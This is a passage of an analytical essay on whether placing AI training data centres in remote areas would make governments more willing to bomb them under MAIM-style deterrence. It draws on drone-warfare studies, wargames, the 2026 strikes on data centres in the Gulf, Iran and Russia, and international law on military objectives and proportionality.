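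Fear of retaliation seems to have had a similar effect on Trump a month earlier. According to the Lowy Institute, one option before him appeared certain to bring Iranian retaliation against the Gulf states' energy and water desalination plants. On 7 April he threatened that "a whole civilisation will die tonight", but as his deadline approached he accepted a ceasefire brokered by Pakistan. The threat shocked many of his supporters, so opinion at home may also have played a part. Still, Iran's ability to retaliate probably mattered more to him than the number of Iranians who would die, since he had publicly threatened to kill far more of them.

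If this is right, remote siting leaves one of the stronger restraints, fear of retaliation, mostly in place, because the victim's missiles would be just as dangerous wherever its data centre stood.

### When leaders think survival is at stake

MAIM assumes that a state will threaten sabotage because it fears permanent defeat, and history suggests that this is when governments care least about civilians. The political scientist Alexander Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that states deliberately attack civilians mainly when a long, costly war makes them desperate to win or to save their own soldiers' lives, or when they are fighting to seize territory and its inhabitants stand in the way. Democracies have done so too, as when Britain blockaded Germany's food supply in the First World War and the United States burned Japanese cities in the Second. According to Stanford News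 (2017), 85 per cent of Americans polled in August 1945 approved of the atomic bombings.

Downes writes about governments that killed civilians on purpose. A government that bombed a data centre would be trying to destroy chips and would kill civilians as a side effect, which most people find easier to excuse. If desperate governments will target civilians, they will presumably also bomb a data centre, whether it is in a desert or a suburb.

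The desperation that Downes describes, though, differs significantly from the fear that MAIM assumes. Britain and the United States had already lost very large numbers of people when they turned to these methods, whereas a government watching a rival train an AI model has lost nobody. Its fear rests on a forecast about superintelligence that its own advisers may dispute, and on Mazarr's view the danger would arrive in small steps, not in one decisive moment. Its leaders may be alarmed without being desperate. They would still have reason to ask how many people a strike would kill, and they may still have other options, such as hacking or negotiation.

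A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows when remote siting would change a leader's decision. Suppose that a leader counts every 100 deaths as one unit of harm, and expects retaliation and other consequences to add 5 units wherever the data centre is. A strike on the urban site, with 260 deaths, would then do 7.6 units of harm, and a strike on the remote site, with 62 deaths, about 5.6. If stopping the rival's project is worth 4 units to the leader, neither site is worth attacking, and if it is worth 20, both are. Remote siting changes the decision only if stopping the project is worth between 5.6 and 7.6 units, because the leader would then attack the remote site but not the urban one.

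That range is two units wide, because its width depends only on how many fewer people a strike on the remote site would kill and how much the leader cares about each of them. If a nuclear power's retaliation would do 50 units of harm instead of 5, the range runs from 50.6 to 52.6, and it would be something of a coincidence if the value a leader placed on stopping the project fell inside it. The range widens if more deaths also mean harsher retaliation. For example, if retaliation would do 8 units of harm after a strike on the urban site but still 5 after a strike on the remote one, the leader would attack only the remote site whenever stopping the project was worth between 5.6 and 10.6 units.

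Expected civilian deaths hold a government back most when it sees a rival's AI project as a serious but survivable problem, and when it fears little retaliation except what the deaths would provoke. They matter least when a state believes its rival is about to gain permanent control over it, which is the situation MAIM is built on. Remote siting would then save lives and probably cause few extra attacks. But a government may be worried for years before it becomes desperate, if it ever does, and during those years it might order a strike on an isolated data centre that it would not have ordered on one in a city.

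## Whether drones and precision weapons led to more frequent use of force

Drones and precision-guided weapons are the best-studied case of technology that reduces the loss of life from using force. If governments generally use force more often when it kills fewer people, as the objection to remote siting assumes, then governments with these weapons should have used force more often than they otherwise would have. Critics of drones have long argued that this happened, and researchers have since looked for the effect in opinion surveys, strike counts and wargames.

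### The moral-hazard argument

Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means that people tend to take more risks when they do not bear the consequences. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied the idea to drones in *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (The Stone, 2013). They compare a government whose drone pilots sit thousands of miles from the battlefield to Gyges, a shepherd in Plato who finds a ring that makes him invisible and soon seduces the queen. Both can act without suffering for it. Kaag and Kreps think public opposition to losing soldiers is one of the main ways citizens hold a government to account, so a leader who risks no soldiers may see no need for citizens' consent. They also worry that accurate weapons will make policymakers careless about whom they choose to kill.

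In *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012), David Cortright writes that he fears drones weaken the moral and political constraints on going to war, though he does not object to keeping soldiers safe. *Moral Hazard* (Providence, 2016) gives a possible example: President Obama used armed drones in Libya, Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan in ways that he arguably would not have used crewed aircraft.

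Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, use the logic of bargaining to explain why drones might lead to more frequent use of force. Fighting harms both sides, so there is usually a range of settlements that both would prefer to war. Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 10 by fighting one. Each would then accept any share above 40, so any split between 40 and 60 suits both. If drones cut the first state's losses to 2, it will want at least 48, and the range narrows. A deal is still possible, but a smaller misjudgement can now prevent it. Remote siting would presumably narrow the range from both ends, because the attacker would face a smaller penalty for killing civilians and the victim would lose fewer of them.

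Defenders of drones reply that they replace deadlier weapons. Nextgov's *Can we wage a just drone war?* (2012) summarises their case that small, precise strikes kill fewer civilians than other weapons and avoid the costs and risks of a larger war. Erik Voeten's *Is the Marginal Cost of a Drone Strike Too Low?* (2012) complains that critics who stress civilian deaths do not discuss what, if anything, the strikes replace. Drone strikes can save lives by replacing an invasion, but they can also add deaths where no force would otherwise have been used. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whose work Walsh and Schulzke discuss, expect drones to make major wars less likely and small ones much easier.

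For data centres, the equivalent question is whether a rival that bombs a remote campus would otherwise have bombed an urban one or bombed nothing.

However, the comparison is limited because drones mainly spare the attacker's own forces, whereas remote siting spares the other side's civilians. A government that fires a long-range missile at a data centre risks no pilot, wherever the data centre is. It therefore already has most of the advantages of drones, and remote siting would add the further advantage of sparing civilians.

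### What the experiments measured

Walsh and Schulzke asked 1,000 American adults to imagine being the defence secretary and to choose between two proposed attacks in each of five rounds. Each attack had six features that varied at random, including the weapon, the objective, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian casualties.

People preferred drones to ground troops, but they liked crewed aircraft nearly as much as drones, and the small difference could have been due to chance. Using a drone instead of ground troops also mattered less than reducing the likelihood of civilian casualties from high to low. The effect of civilian casualties is more relevant to remote siting, because a strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer civilians. A more recent American experiment by Allison, Herzog and Sukin had a similar result. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *What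 makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, their respondents favoured strikes that killed fewer civilians even when those strikes were less likely to succeed.

Another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments shows why drones were popular. Participants read one of three versions of a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen, in which the United States would attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Readers of the drone version expected far fewer American casualties, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths. The extra support for drones therefore came from the safety of American forces, and that part of the effect does not carry over to data centres.

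Even that effect may be exaggerated. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), which repeats and extends this research in three further experiments, points out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts that would be especially dangerous for ground troops. People who read about a drone strike may therefore imagine a different war from people who read about paratroopers, and this could explain part of the difference in their responses.

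Walsh and Schulzke also tested moral hazard directly. If drones encourage recklessness, people should be more willing to support drone strikes that will probably fail or that have a peaceful alternative, but they were not. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the argument as it applies to voters, but weaker evidence about leaders, who can order a drone strike without seeking approval.

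Walsh (2015), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argues that people expect better results from precise weapons and so forgive civilian deaths less readily. Lawfare describes an online experiment by Walsh in which 1,248 Americans read invented news stories that differed in whether drones were used, how likely the mission was to succeed and how likely civilians were to die. For their later book, Walsh and Schulzke told some people to expect few civilian casualties and others to expect more, then described the same outcome to everyone. Those who had expected few felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families.

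If an attacker promised a clean strike on an isolated campus and then killed 200 builders, it might face more anger than if it had promised nothing. But Walsh and Schulzke also found that support fell when an attack endangered civilians unnecessarily, which is another reason to expect voters to accept an attack on a remote campus more readily than one on a suburb.

### What strike counts can show

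American strikes outside declared war zones rose sharply as drones came into use. Purkiss and Serle (2017), in *Obama's Covert Drone War in Numbers*, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President Bush and 563 under Obama, most of them by drones. The increase seems to support the critics, but having drones was not enough to cause it, since Bush had armed drones for most of his presidency and used them sparingly until his last year.

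Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) lists annual strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia during the Obama years, with low and high estimates of the civilians killed. The last column below divides the midpoint of those estimates by the number of strikes. Drones carried out about 95 per cent of the strikes.

| Year | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
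| 2009 | 57 | 98–108 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 101 | 18–25 | 0.2 |
| 2011 | 88 | 53–67 | 0.7 |
| 2012 | 106 | 20–21 | 0.2 |
| 2013 | 53 | 20–26 | 0.4 |
| 2014 | 42 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 39 | 2 | 0.05 |

Between 2009 and 2010 strikes became much less deadly to civilians and nearly twice as frequent, as the objection would predict. Between 2012 and 2015 they became less deadly again, but their number fell by more than 60 per cent. So there is no steady relationship between deadliness and frequency in these figures. The death counts are also much less certain than the strike counts. Purkiss and Serle give a range of 384 to 807 civilians killed over Obama's two terms, well above New America's total.

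Changes in the rules explain some of this. Until 2008, according to Walsh and Schulzke, the United States attacked in Pakistan only when it had located a named militant leader. Early that year it began to allow strikes on groups of armed men who behaved like militants, as long as no civilians were nearby. Strikes in Pakistan rose from about four in 2007 to at least 34 in 2008 and roughly 120 in 2010. After Pakistani politicians protested about civilian deaths, American officials tightened the rules in early 2012, though strikes had already begun to fall in 2011. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CIA drone strikes in Pakistan fall to lowest level in 8 years* (2016) put the total for 2015 at 13.

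The 2008 change is probably the closest parallel to remote siting in the history of drones. When a target was away from civilians, officials were willing to attack on weaker evidence about who was there. A leader who suspected a rival of training a dangerous AI might likewise accept weaker evidence before attacking an isolated campus, because a mistake would kill few people. The increase also had other causes. Walsh and Schulzke note that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were losing support at the time and that the hunt for Osama bin Laden was failing, so drones offered a new approach that put no more American troops at risk.

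The wars changed as well. Most American troops left Afghanistan at the end of 2014, and air attacks there then increased. The New Arab's *Obama's drone war* reports that American aircraft dropped 1,337 weapons in 2016, 40 per cent more than in 2015. Some of those attacks presumably replaced operations by soldiers, as defenders of drones would expect. In 2017, by contrast, the drones were much the same as the year before but there was a new president. Strikes doubled in Somalia and tripled in Yemen that year, according to Truthout's *US counter terror air strikes double in Trump's first year*.

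None of these counts can show what Bush or Obama would have done without drones. They would probably have attacked less often in places like Yemen, where sending troops would have been hard to justify, but no one knows how much less. The counts are an even poorer guide to attacks on AI compute. Militants in Pakistan had almost no way to hit back at the United States, so sparing American pilots and local civilians removed most of the immediate downsides of a strike. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival would still risk retaliation.

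### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) starts from this contrast. Here the drone was the target, so using it instead of a crewed aircraft spared lives on the side under attack. That makes the case a closer match for remote siting than the strikes in Pakistan, where drones were the weapons.

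Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams, each playing American planners. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

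None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. Their proposals included a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. A player on one of these teams said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

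Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike. They too favoured milder responses when the aircraft lost was a drone. President Trump's behaviour in June 2019 fits the pattern. He called off the strikes on Iran, and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead. He said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been in the drone.

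If the same held for data centres, a strike on a remote site would be less likely to start a war than one on a city. But in the worked example above, a strike on the finished remote site still kills 10 staff, more than twice the number of crew whose deaths led all three teams to recommend strikes. In the survey, officers wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot was rescued. A warning that got everyone out before the strike might therefore limit retaliation more than the site's remoteness would.

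The players also considered the Predator nearly disposable. A Predator costs about $4 million, whereas Meta has committed more than $50 billion to its campus in Louisiana. One officer said that the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft could have justified sending in special forces or launching a strike, and a data centre training a country's most advanced AI would surely count as sensitive. It would also probably be on the victim's own territory, where an attack is likely to provoke more anger than the loss of an aircraft abroad.

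Milder retaliation can also encourage attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected to get away with it. He concludes in Space Daily that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning hostile acts that states can commit without starting a war. A strike on an isolated data centre might become such an act, more serious than a cyberattack but less serious than bombing a suburb. If governments attacked isolated sites three times as often as urban ones, and each attack was half as likely to lead to war, the overall risk of war would be 50 per cent higher. If each attack was only a quarter as likely to lead to war, the risk would be 25 per cent lower.

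## The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf and in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 provided the first direct evidence of how governments at war treat data centres. Iran hit buildings of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and an apparently American or Israeli missile hit a data centre in Tehran. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the Iranian attack of 1 March as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

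### The strikes in order

On Sunday 1 March Iranian Shahed drones struck two AWS data centres in the Emirates. AWS's first notice mentioned only "objects" that had caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, and about 60 AWS services in the region stopped working. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that AWS later confirmed direct drone hits on both buildings and damage to a third site, in Bahrain, from a strike nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris, so Iran may not have been aiming at that building.

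The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that all three sites went offline and that banks and payment systems lost service. The digital-rights group SMEX says the taxi and delivery app Careem, two payment companies and the software company Snowflake were also affected.

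Nobody seems to have died in the strikes. A search found no report of a death at any Amazon site, though Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) noted that AWS did not disclose whether any staff were injured. RUSI puts the strikes before sunrise, but AWS's notice timed the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates. If AWS is right, the drones came in daylight, though at a weekend.

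On 11 March a missile hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the centre held salary data for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guard. The strike interrupted soldiers' pay and, at least for a time, the bank's online services. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. That one may be Bank Sepah's. Neither source gives a death toll.

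Drone activity disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Bahrain again later in March, although the company did not confirm direct damage, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). On 1 April another drone struck an Amazon data centre there, according to a Financial Times report cited in Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. AWS divides each region into several "availability zones", separate clusters of data centres, so that customers can keep operating if one fails. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, and the whole region then became unavailable.

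Two further Iranian claims are less certain. On 2 April Iranian state media announced an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Modern War Institute treats the damage as fact, whereas Georgia Tech reports only the claim. In July, after the ceasefire broke down, the Revolutionary Guard said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. It called this a response to American air strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, found no independent confirmation and no immediate comment from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. AWS dates the loss of its Bahrain region to April, so any missiles that landed in July probably hit a service that customers had already left.

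The full damage became clear only in September, when AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the Emirates (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). In March Harding had called the damage moderate. Most Bahrain customers had followed AWS's advice and moved their work elsewhere in time. According to Markovic (2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*), those who had not, and had no other copy, lost their data permanently.

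A few drones therefore put large data centres out of service for longer than the six months Delaney uses as his test of successful sabotage. A small physical attack might pass that test against a victim with no spare chips elsewhere. Amazon's customers escaped most of the harm by switching to other regions, which a company with most of its chips on one training campus could not do.

### Iran's threats and what came of them

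Iran attacked before it made threats, and its first list of technology targets came ten days after the first drones. Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard, published the list of 29 sites, some of them offices, belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. It said Iran's legitimate targets were expanding because the conflict was becoming an "infrastructure war". The list appeared on the day of the Bank Sepah strike and may have been a reply to it, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

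| Date in 2026 | Threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 29 sites of seven American companies in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates | Drone activity disrupted Amazon in Bahrain about two weeks later |
| 31 March | 18 companies, including Apple, Intel, Meta and the Emirati AI company G42 | A drone hit Amazon in Bahrain the next day; Iran claimed a hit on Oracle in Dubai the day after |
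| April | Stargate UAE, the large AI campus in Abu Dhabi | No reported strike |
| October | Governments, funds and firms that help AI companies "aiding invasions" | No reported strike by late October |

The lists were a poor guide to where drones would strike next. The known hits after these threats fell on Amazon, which Iran had already attacked without warning, and possibly on Oracle. Most of the other listed companies seem to have escaped. SMEX reports that another firm, the British operator Pure DC, paused all its investments in the region after one of its sites in the Emirates was damaged.

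The threat against Stargate UAE matters most for AI compute. The campus is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt complex led by G42, and OpenAI is one of its partners. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not publicly known until then. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

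Nobody outside Iran's government knows why the campus was not hit. It was still under construction, so a strike would have destroyed less computing power than one a year later and might have killed builders. The ceasefire came in the same month. Iran may also have preferred to keep the threat available, since an undamaged $30 billion project gives the Emirates more to lose.

### Why Iran chose these sites

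Iranian state television said the March attacks were meant to highlight the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. There is little evidence that they played such a role. UNIDIR knows of no public information on whether the sites were contributing to military operations, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they were. Georgia Tech cites researchers at Just Security, who say American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on its bases unless granted an exception. The researchers knew of no exception here.

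In a Georgia Tech article, a doctoral researcher in international security suspects that Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf "because they could be hit". The researcher notes that the buildings were large, fairly fragile and without air defences of their own, and they were within range of Iran's missiles. An $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana would have been a much better target if Iran had chosen by contribution to American military AI, but its missiles cannot reach Indiana. According to The Intercept, the 500,000 chips there helped to build Claude, the AI model that American forces reportedly used to speed up their air strikes on Iran.

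RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the data centres in the Emirates, and stray drones are an unlikely explanation for two direct hits on one company's buildings in a day. RUSI suggests several motives, including damaging the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and harming the American technology companies that drive the US stock market. Iran most likely wanted to hurt investors and picked buildings it could easily reach.

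No analyst suggests that Iran chose data centres because few people would die. Its weapons also hit airports and hotels, so its commanders were evidently not attacking only empty places. The strike on Bank Sepah differs because the bank handled the Iranian army's payroll, which gave an attacker an obvious military reason to hit it.

The objection to remote siting assumes that having civilians nearby gives a data centre some protection, yet Iran hit commercial sites that served nearby cities and seems to have killed nobody. The Shahed drones were evidently not powerful enough to kill many people nearby. With weapons like these, even a data centre in a city can be attacked with few deaths, so remote siting would not have made Iran's attacks much easier to order. It would matter more for attacks with large missiles or repeated bombing, which might be needed to destroy a whole training campus.

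### How the victims responded

The United States is not reported to have retaliated for the data centre strikes in particular. It was already bombing Iran in March, so a separate response would have been hard to distinguish from the rest of the war. In July, Washington described a round of air strikes as its response to an attack on one commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz. It did not describe any strikes as a response to the attacks on Amazon's data centres. Harding wanted Washington to declare that an attack on the assets of critical American companies is an attack on the United States, and to meet the first test of that policy with "decisive force". There is no public sign that Washington has adopted the policy.

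Amazon advised its customers to leave, helped them move and, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, stopped charging for services in the affected areas. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. A consultant who would have called the Middle East one of the most robust markets for data centres at the start of the year told EnterpriseAM that now "we need to wait and see".

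The Emirates changed its plans most. Six people told Reuters that its officials began reviewing them soon after the first strikes. Instead of one campus of ten square miles, the country will probably build a network of sites, with air defences, blast-resistant concrete and some facilities underground. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that AI data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, a claim the Emirates may now test. Stargate UAE is expected to go ahead with some extra protection, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

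So Iran's attacks and threats had an effect, but they did not cause the slowdown that MAIM needs. The Emirates is looking for ways to build the same computing power where Iran would find it harder to destroy. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the complex, had not signed a lease by September. But OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress, and the delay may have ordinary commercial causes.

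Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* presents the redesign as the result of Iranian operations. The newspaper is partisan and "dismantle" is an exaggeration, but Iranian officials may believe its account, which would give them a reason to make more threats. In October the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who give AI companies finance, land or energy.

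### Whether attacks on data centres are becoming normal

After the March strikes, RUSI predicted that "where Iran has stepped, others will likely follow", and SMEX warned of a dangerous precedent. Delo later wrote that, judging by what followed, the attack had opened a Pandora's box. A Georgia Tech author doubts that warfare has changed much. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain. Four struck data centres, a small share even of those that reached civilian targets.

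Events since then give the pessimists some support. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company, reportedly in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. Email, payments and navigation services failed. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Within eight months, Iran, Russia, Ukraine and either the United States or Israel had all apparently attacked data centres.

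That does not prove that Iran's example made the later attacks easier. Russia and Ukraine had been bombing each other's power plants and refineries for years and had little need for a precedent to attack data centres too. Other governments may have learned from Iran's attacks that a few drones can close a data centre for months, and that its owner's government may not respond specifically to that loss. Those lessons would encourage imitation even if there had never been a taboo against attacking data centres.

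All of these attacks took place in wars already under way. Once a country is being bombed, hitting one more building adds little risk of escalation, and the attacker has already accepted most of the consequences. Under MAIM, by contrast, a government at peace with its rival would have to start the violence by striking a data centre. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that governments have become more willing to do that.

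The targets were also different. Amazon sold ordinary computing to thousands of customers from its Gulf sites, and nobody has shown that the sites were used to train advanced AI. The damaged sites closest to AI compute were Yandex's, which held three supercomputers built on Nvidia's A100 chip. The A100 dates from 2020 and is far from the frontier, but Russia will struggle to replace the machines because of restrictions on advanced chips. It is unclear from Mint's article how much the loss will set back Russian AI.

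If a frontier training campus served few outside customers, a strike on it could do more lasting damage to its owner and less to the public than a strike on a cloud site, which would make it a more tempting target. The American and Chinese campuses are protected mainly by their location inside large, nuclear-armed countries, which the Modern War Institute expects to deter all but the most aggressive attackers. Ukraine hit data centres in Russia even though Russia has nuclear weapons, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. A government might see itself in the same position if it believed a rival's superintelligence would end its independence.

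## When the law of war allows a strike on a data centre

Before a strike on a data centre, a government's lawyers would have to decide whether their country may use force at all, whether the building is a lawful target, whether the strike would harm too many civilians, and whether the planners have taken enough care. Remote siting mainly affects the judgement about civilian harm. A strike that kills almost nobody can therefore still be illegal, and in peacetime it usually would be.

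### Whether a state may use force at all

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, states may not use or threaten force against one another. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen give three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*: the state where the force is used consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state using force is defending itself under Article 51 against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and must use no more force than the defence requires.

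Corn and Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They concluded that such development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence as a justification. They were writing about hacking, but the conclusion applies even more strongly to bombing.

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence, and that norms will shift once officials understand the stakes. They may be right about how norms will change, but their argument is weak as an account of present law, because Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and a state that trains a model has not attacked anyone.

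Much depends on the meaning of "imminent". In the 1840s the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". American and British officials have since defended a looser reading, mainly for use against terrorists, under which a state may act when it would otherwise lose its last good chance to prevent an attack. The looser reading fits the fear of an intelligence recursion better, since a state that waited might lose the ability to defend itself. But even the looser reading requires that somebody be preparing an attack. A government that fears what a rival might do with a superintelligence the rival has not yet built is guessing about both capability and intention. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear threat, the Security Council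 condemned the attack.

A data centre's isolation would at most make a strike on it look more proportionate as an act of self-defence, which does not help a state that has no right of self-defence.

The threats involved in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may themselves be illegal. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful whenever the force itself would be, so a state that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's training campus in peacetime would probably be breaking the law even if it never fired. Cyberattacks are easier to justify. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data, falls short of force, although it may still be illegal if it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges,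 a use of force, but no state has said so. The law becomes much stricter when a state moves up the MAIM escalation ladder from hacking to missiles, which is also where a data centre's location begins to matter.

Some opponents of superintelligence would change the rules by treaty. *Article XII* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* states that self-defence under Article 51 may require "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence projects. The notes to a similar clause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allow narrowly targeted air strikes once diplomacy has failed, with a review to catch abuses. States that signed might be said to have consented in advance, but the most likely target would be a state that had refused to sign and so had not consented.

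### Which rules bind which states

A missile strike on another country would start an armed conflict, so the law of war would apply from the first missile. It binds both sides equally, regardless of which side was right to fight. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply this to the Gulf, where Iran's bombardment began an armed conflict with the Emirates and another with Bahrain.

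The main text is Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. More than 170 states have joined it, including China and Russia, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Those three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as obligatory. The Protocol applies only between states that have joined it, unless an outsider agrees to follow it, so customary law would govern both sides in a war between China and the United States. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, some states outside the Protocol accept its definition of a lawful target as customary, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses the same definition. The serious disagreements are about how to interpret the rules.

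### Whether the data centre is a military objective

Attackers may aim only at military objectives. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian.

The most relevant criteria for a data centre are its present use and its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the threshold for an effective contribution to military action fairly low. Storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would be enough. A contract between the owner and an army would not be enough by itself, because the facility has to serve the military.

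Having trained a model in the past does not make a data centre a lawful target either. The Intercept asked whether the Amazon site in Indiana that helped to build Claude is now the equivalent of a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that it depends on what the site is doing at the time of the strike. If its owner were fine-tuning a model there (training it further for a specific task) for current military operations, the site could be a target.

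A state worried about superintelligence would want to strike before the model was finished, so it would have to rely on the site's purpose to justify the attack. Klonowska and Schmitt would require future military use to be almost certain. The attacker could easily show this if a government had announced plans to put the model being built there into weapons. If the attacker feared only that a very capable AI might one day win wars, the military advantage of a strike would be hypothetical, and the law requires a "definite" one.

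American lawyers define military targets more broadly than most. The Pentagon accepts attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, even if their connection to the fighting is only financial. The classic example is the Confederacy's cotton, which paid for weapons in the American Civil War. The United States bombed the Islamic State's oil business on similar grounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments want a closer connection to the fighting. An enemy could turn the American view against American companies by arguing that if oil revenue makes a refinery a target, a data centre that earns billions for a country at war is one too. That would go further than the Pentagon, which does not treat a whole economy as a target, but Iran could use the argument to justify attacks meant to hurt American technology firms.

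When in doubt, an attacker must presume that an object is civilian, and the Pentagon's manual accepts this. Doubt is hard to remove in cloud computing because, as *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) explains, providers move work between sites according to demand, so an outsider can rarely tell what a building is doing. A campus that only trains models would be easier to identify because it has a single use, but a desert campus with thousands of outside customers would be just as hard to classify as one in a city.

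### Whether the civilian harm is excessive

Even if a data centre is a military objective, the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack on it if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Remote siting makes its main legal difference under this rule. In the worked example above, a strike on the finished urban data centre killed 200 neighbours, while a strike on the remote one killed two.

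The proportionality rule sets no maximum number of civilian deaths. If the military advantage is very large, a lawyer might approve a strike on a data centre in either a remote area or a city, and if it is slight, even the remote strike may be excessive. The location therefore affects whether a strike is lawful only when the advantage falls between these extremes. A state that believed its survival was at stake would presumably claim an enormous advantage, so the rule may do little to stop it from attacking a city site. A sceptical lawyer would reply that an advantage based on a forecast about superintelligence is neither concrete nor direct.

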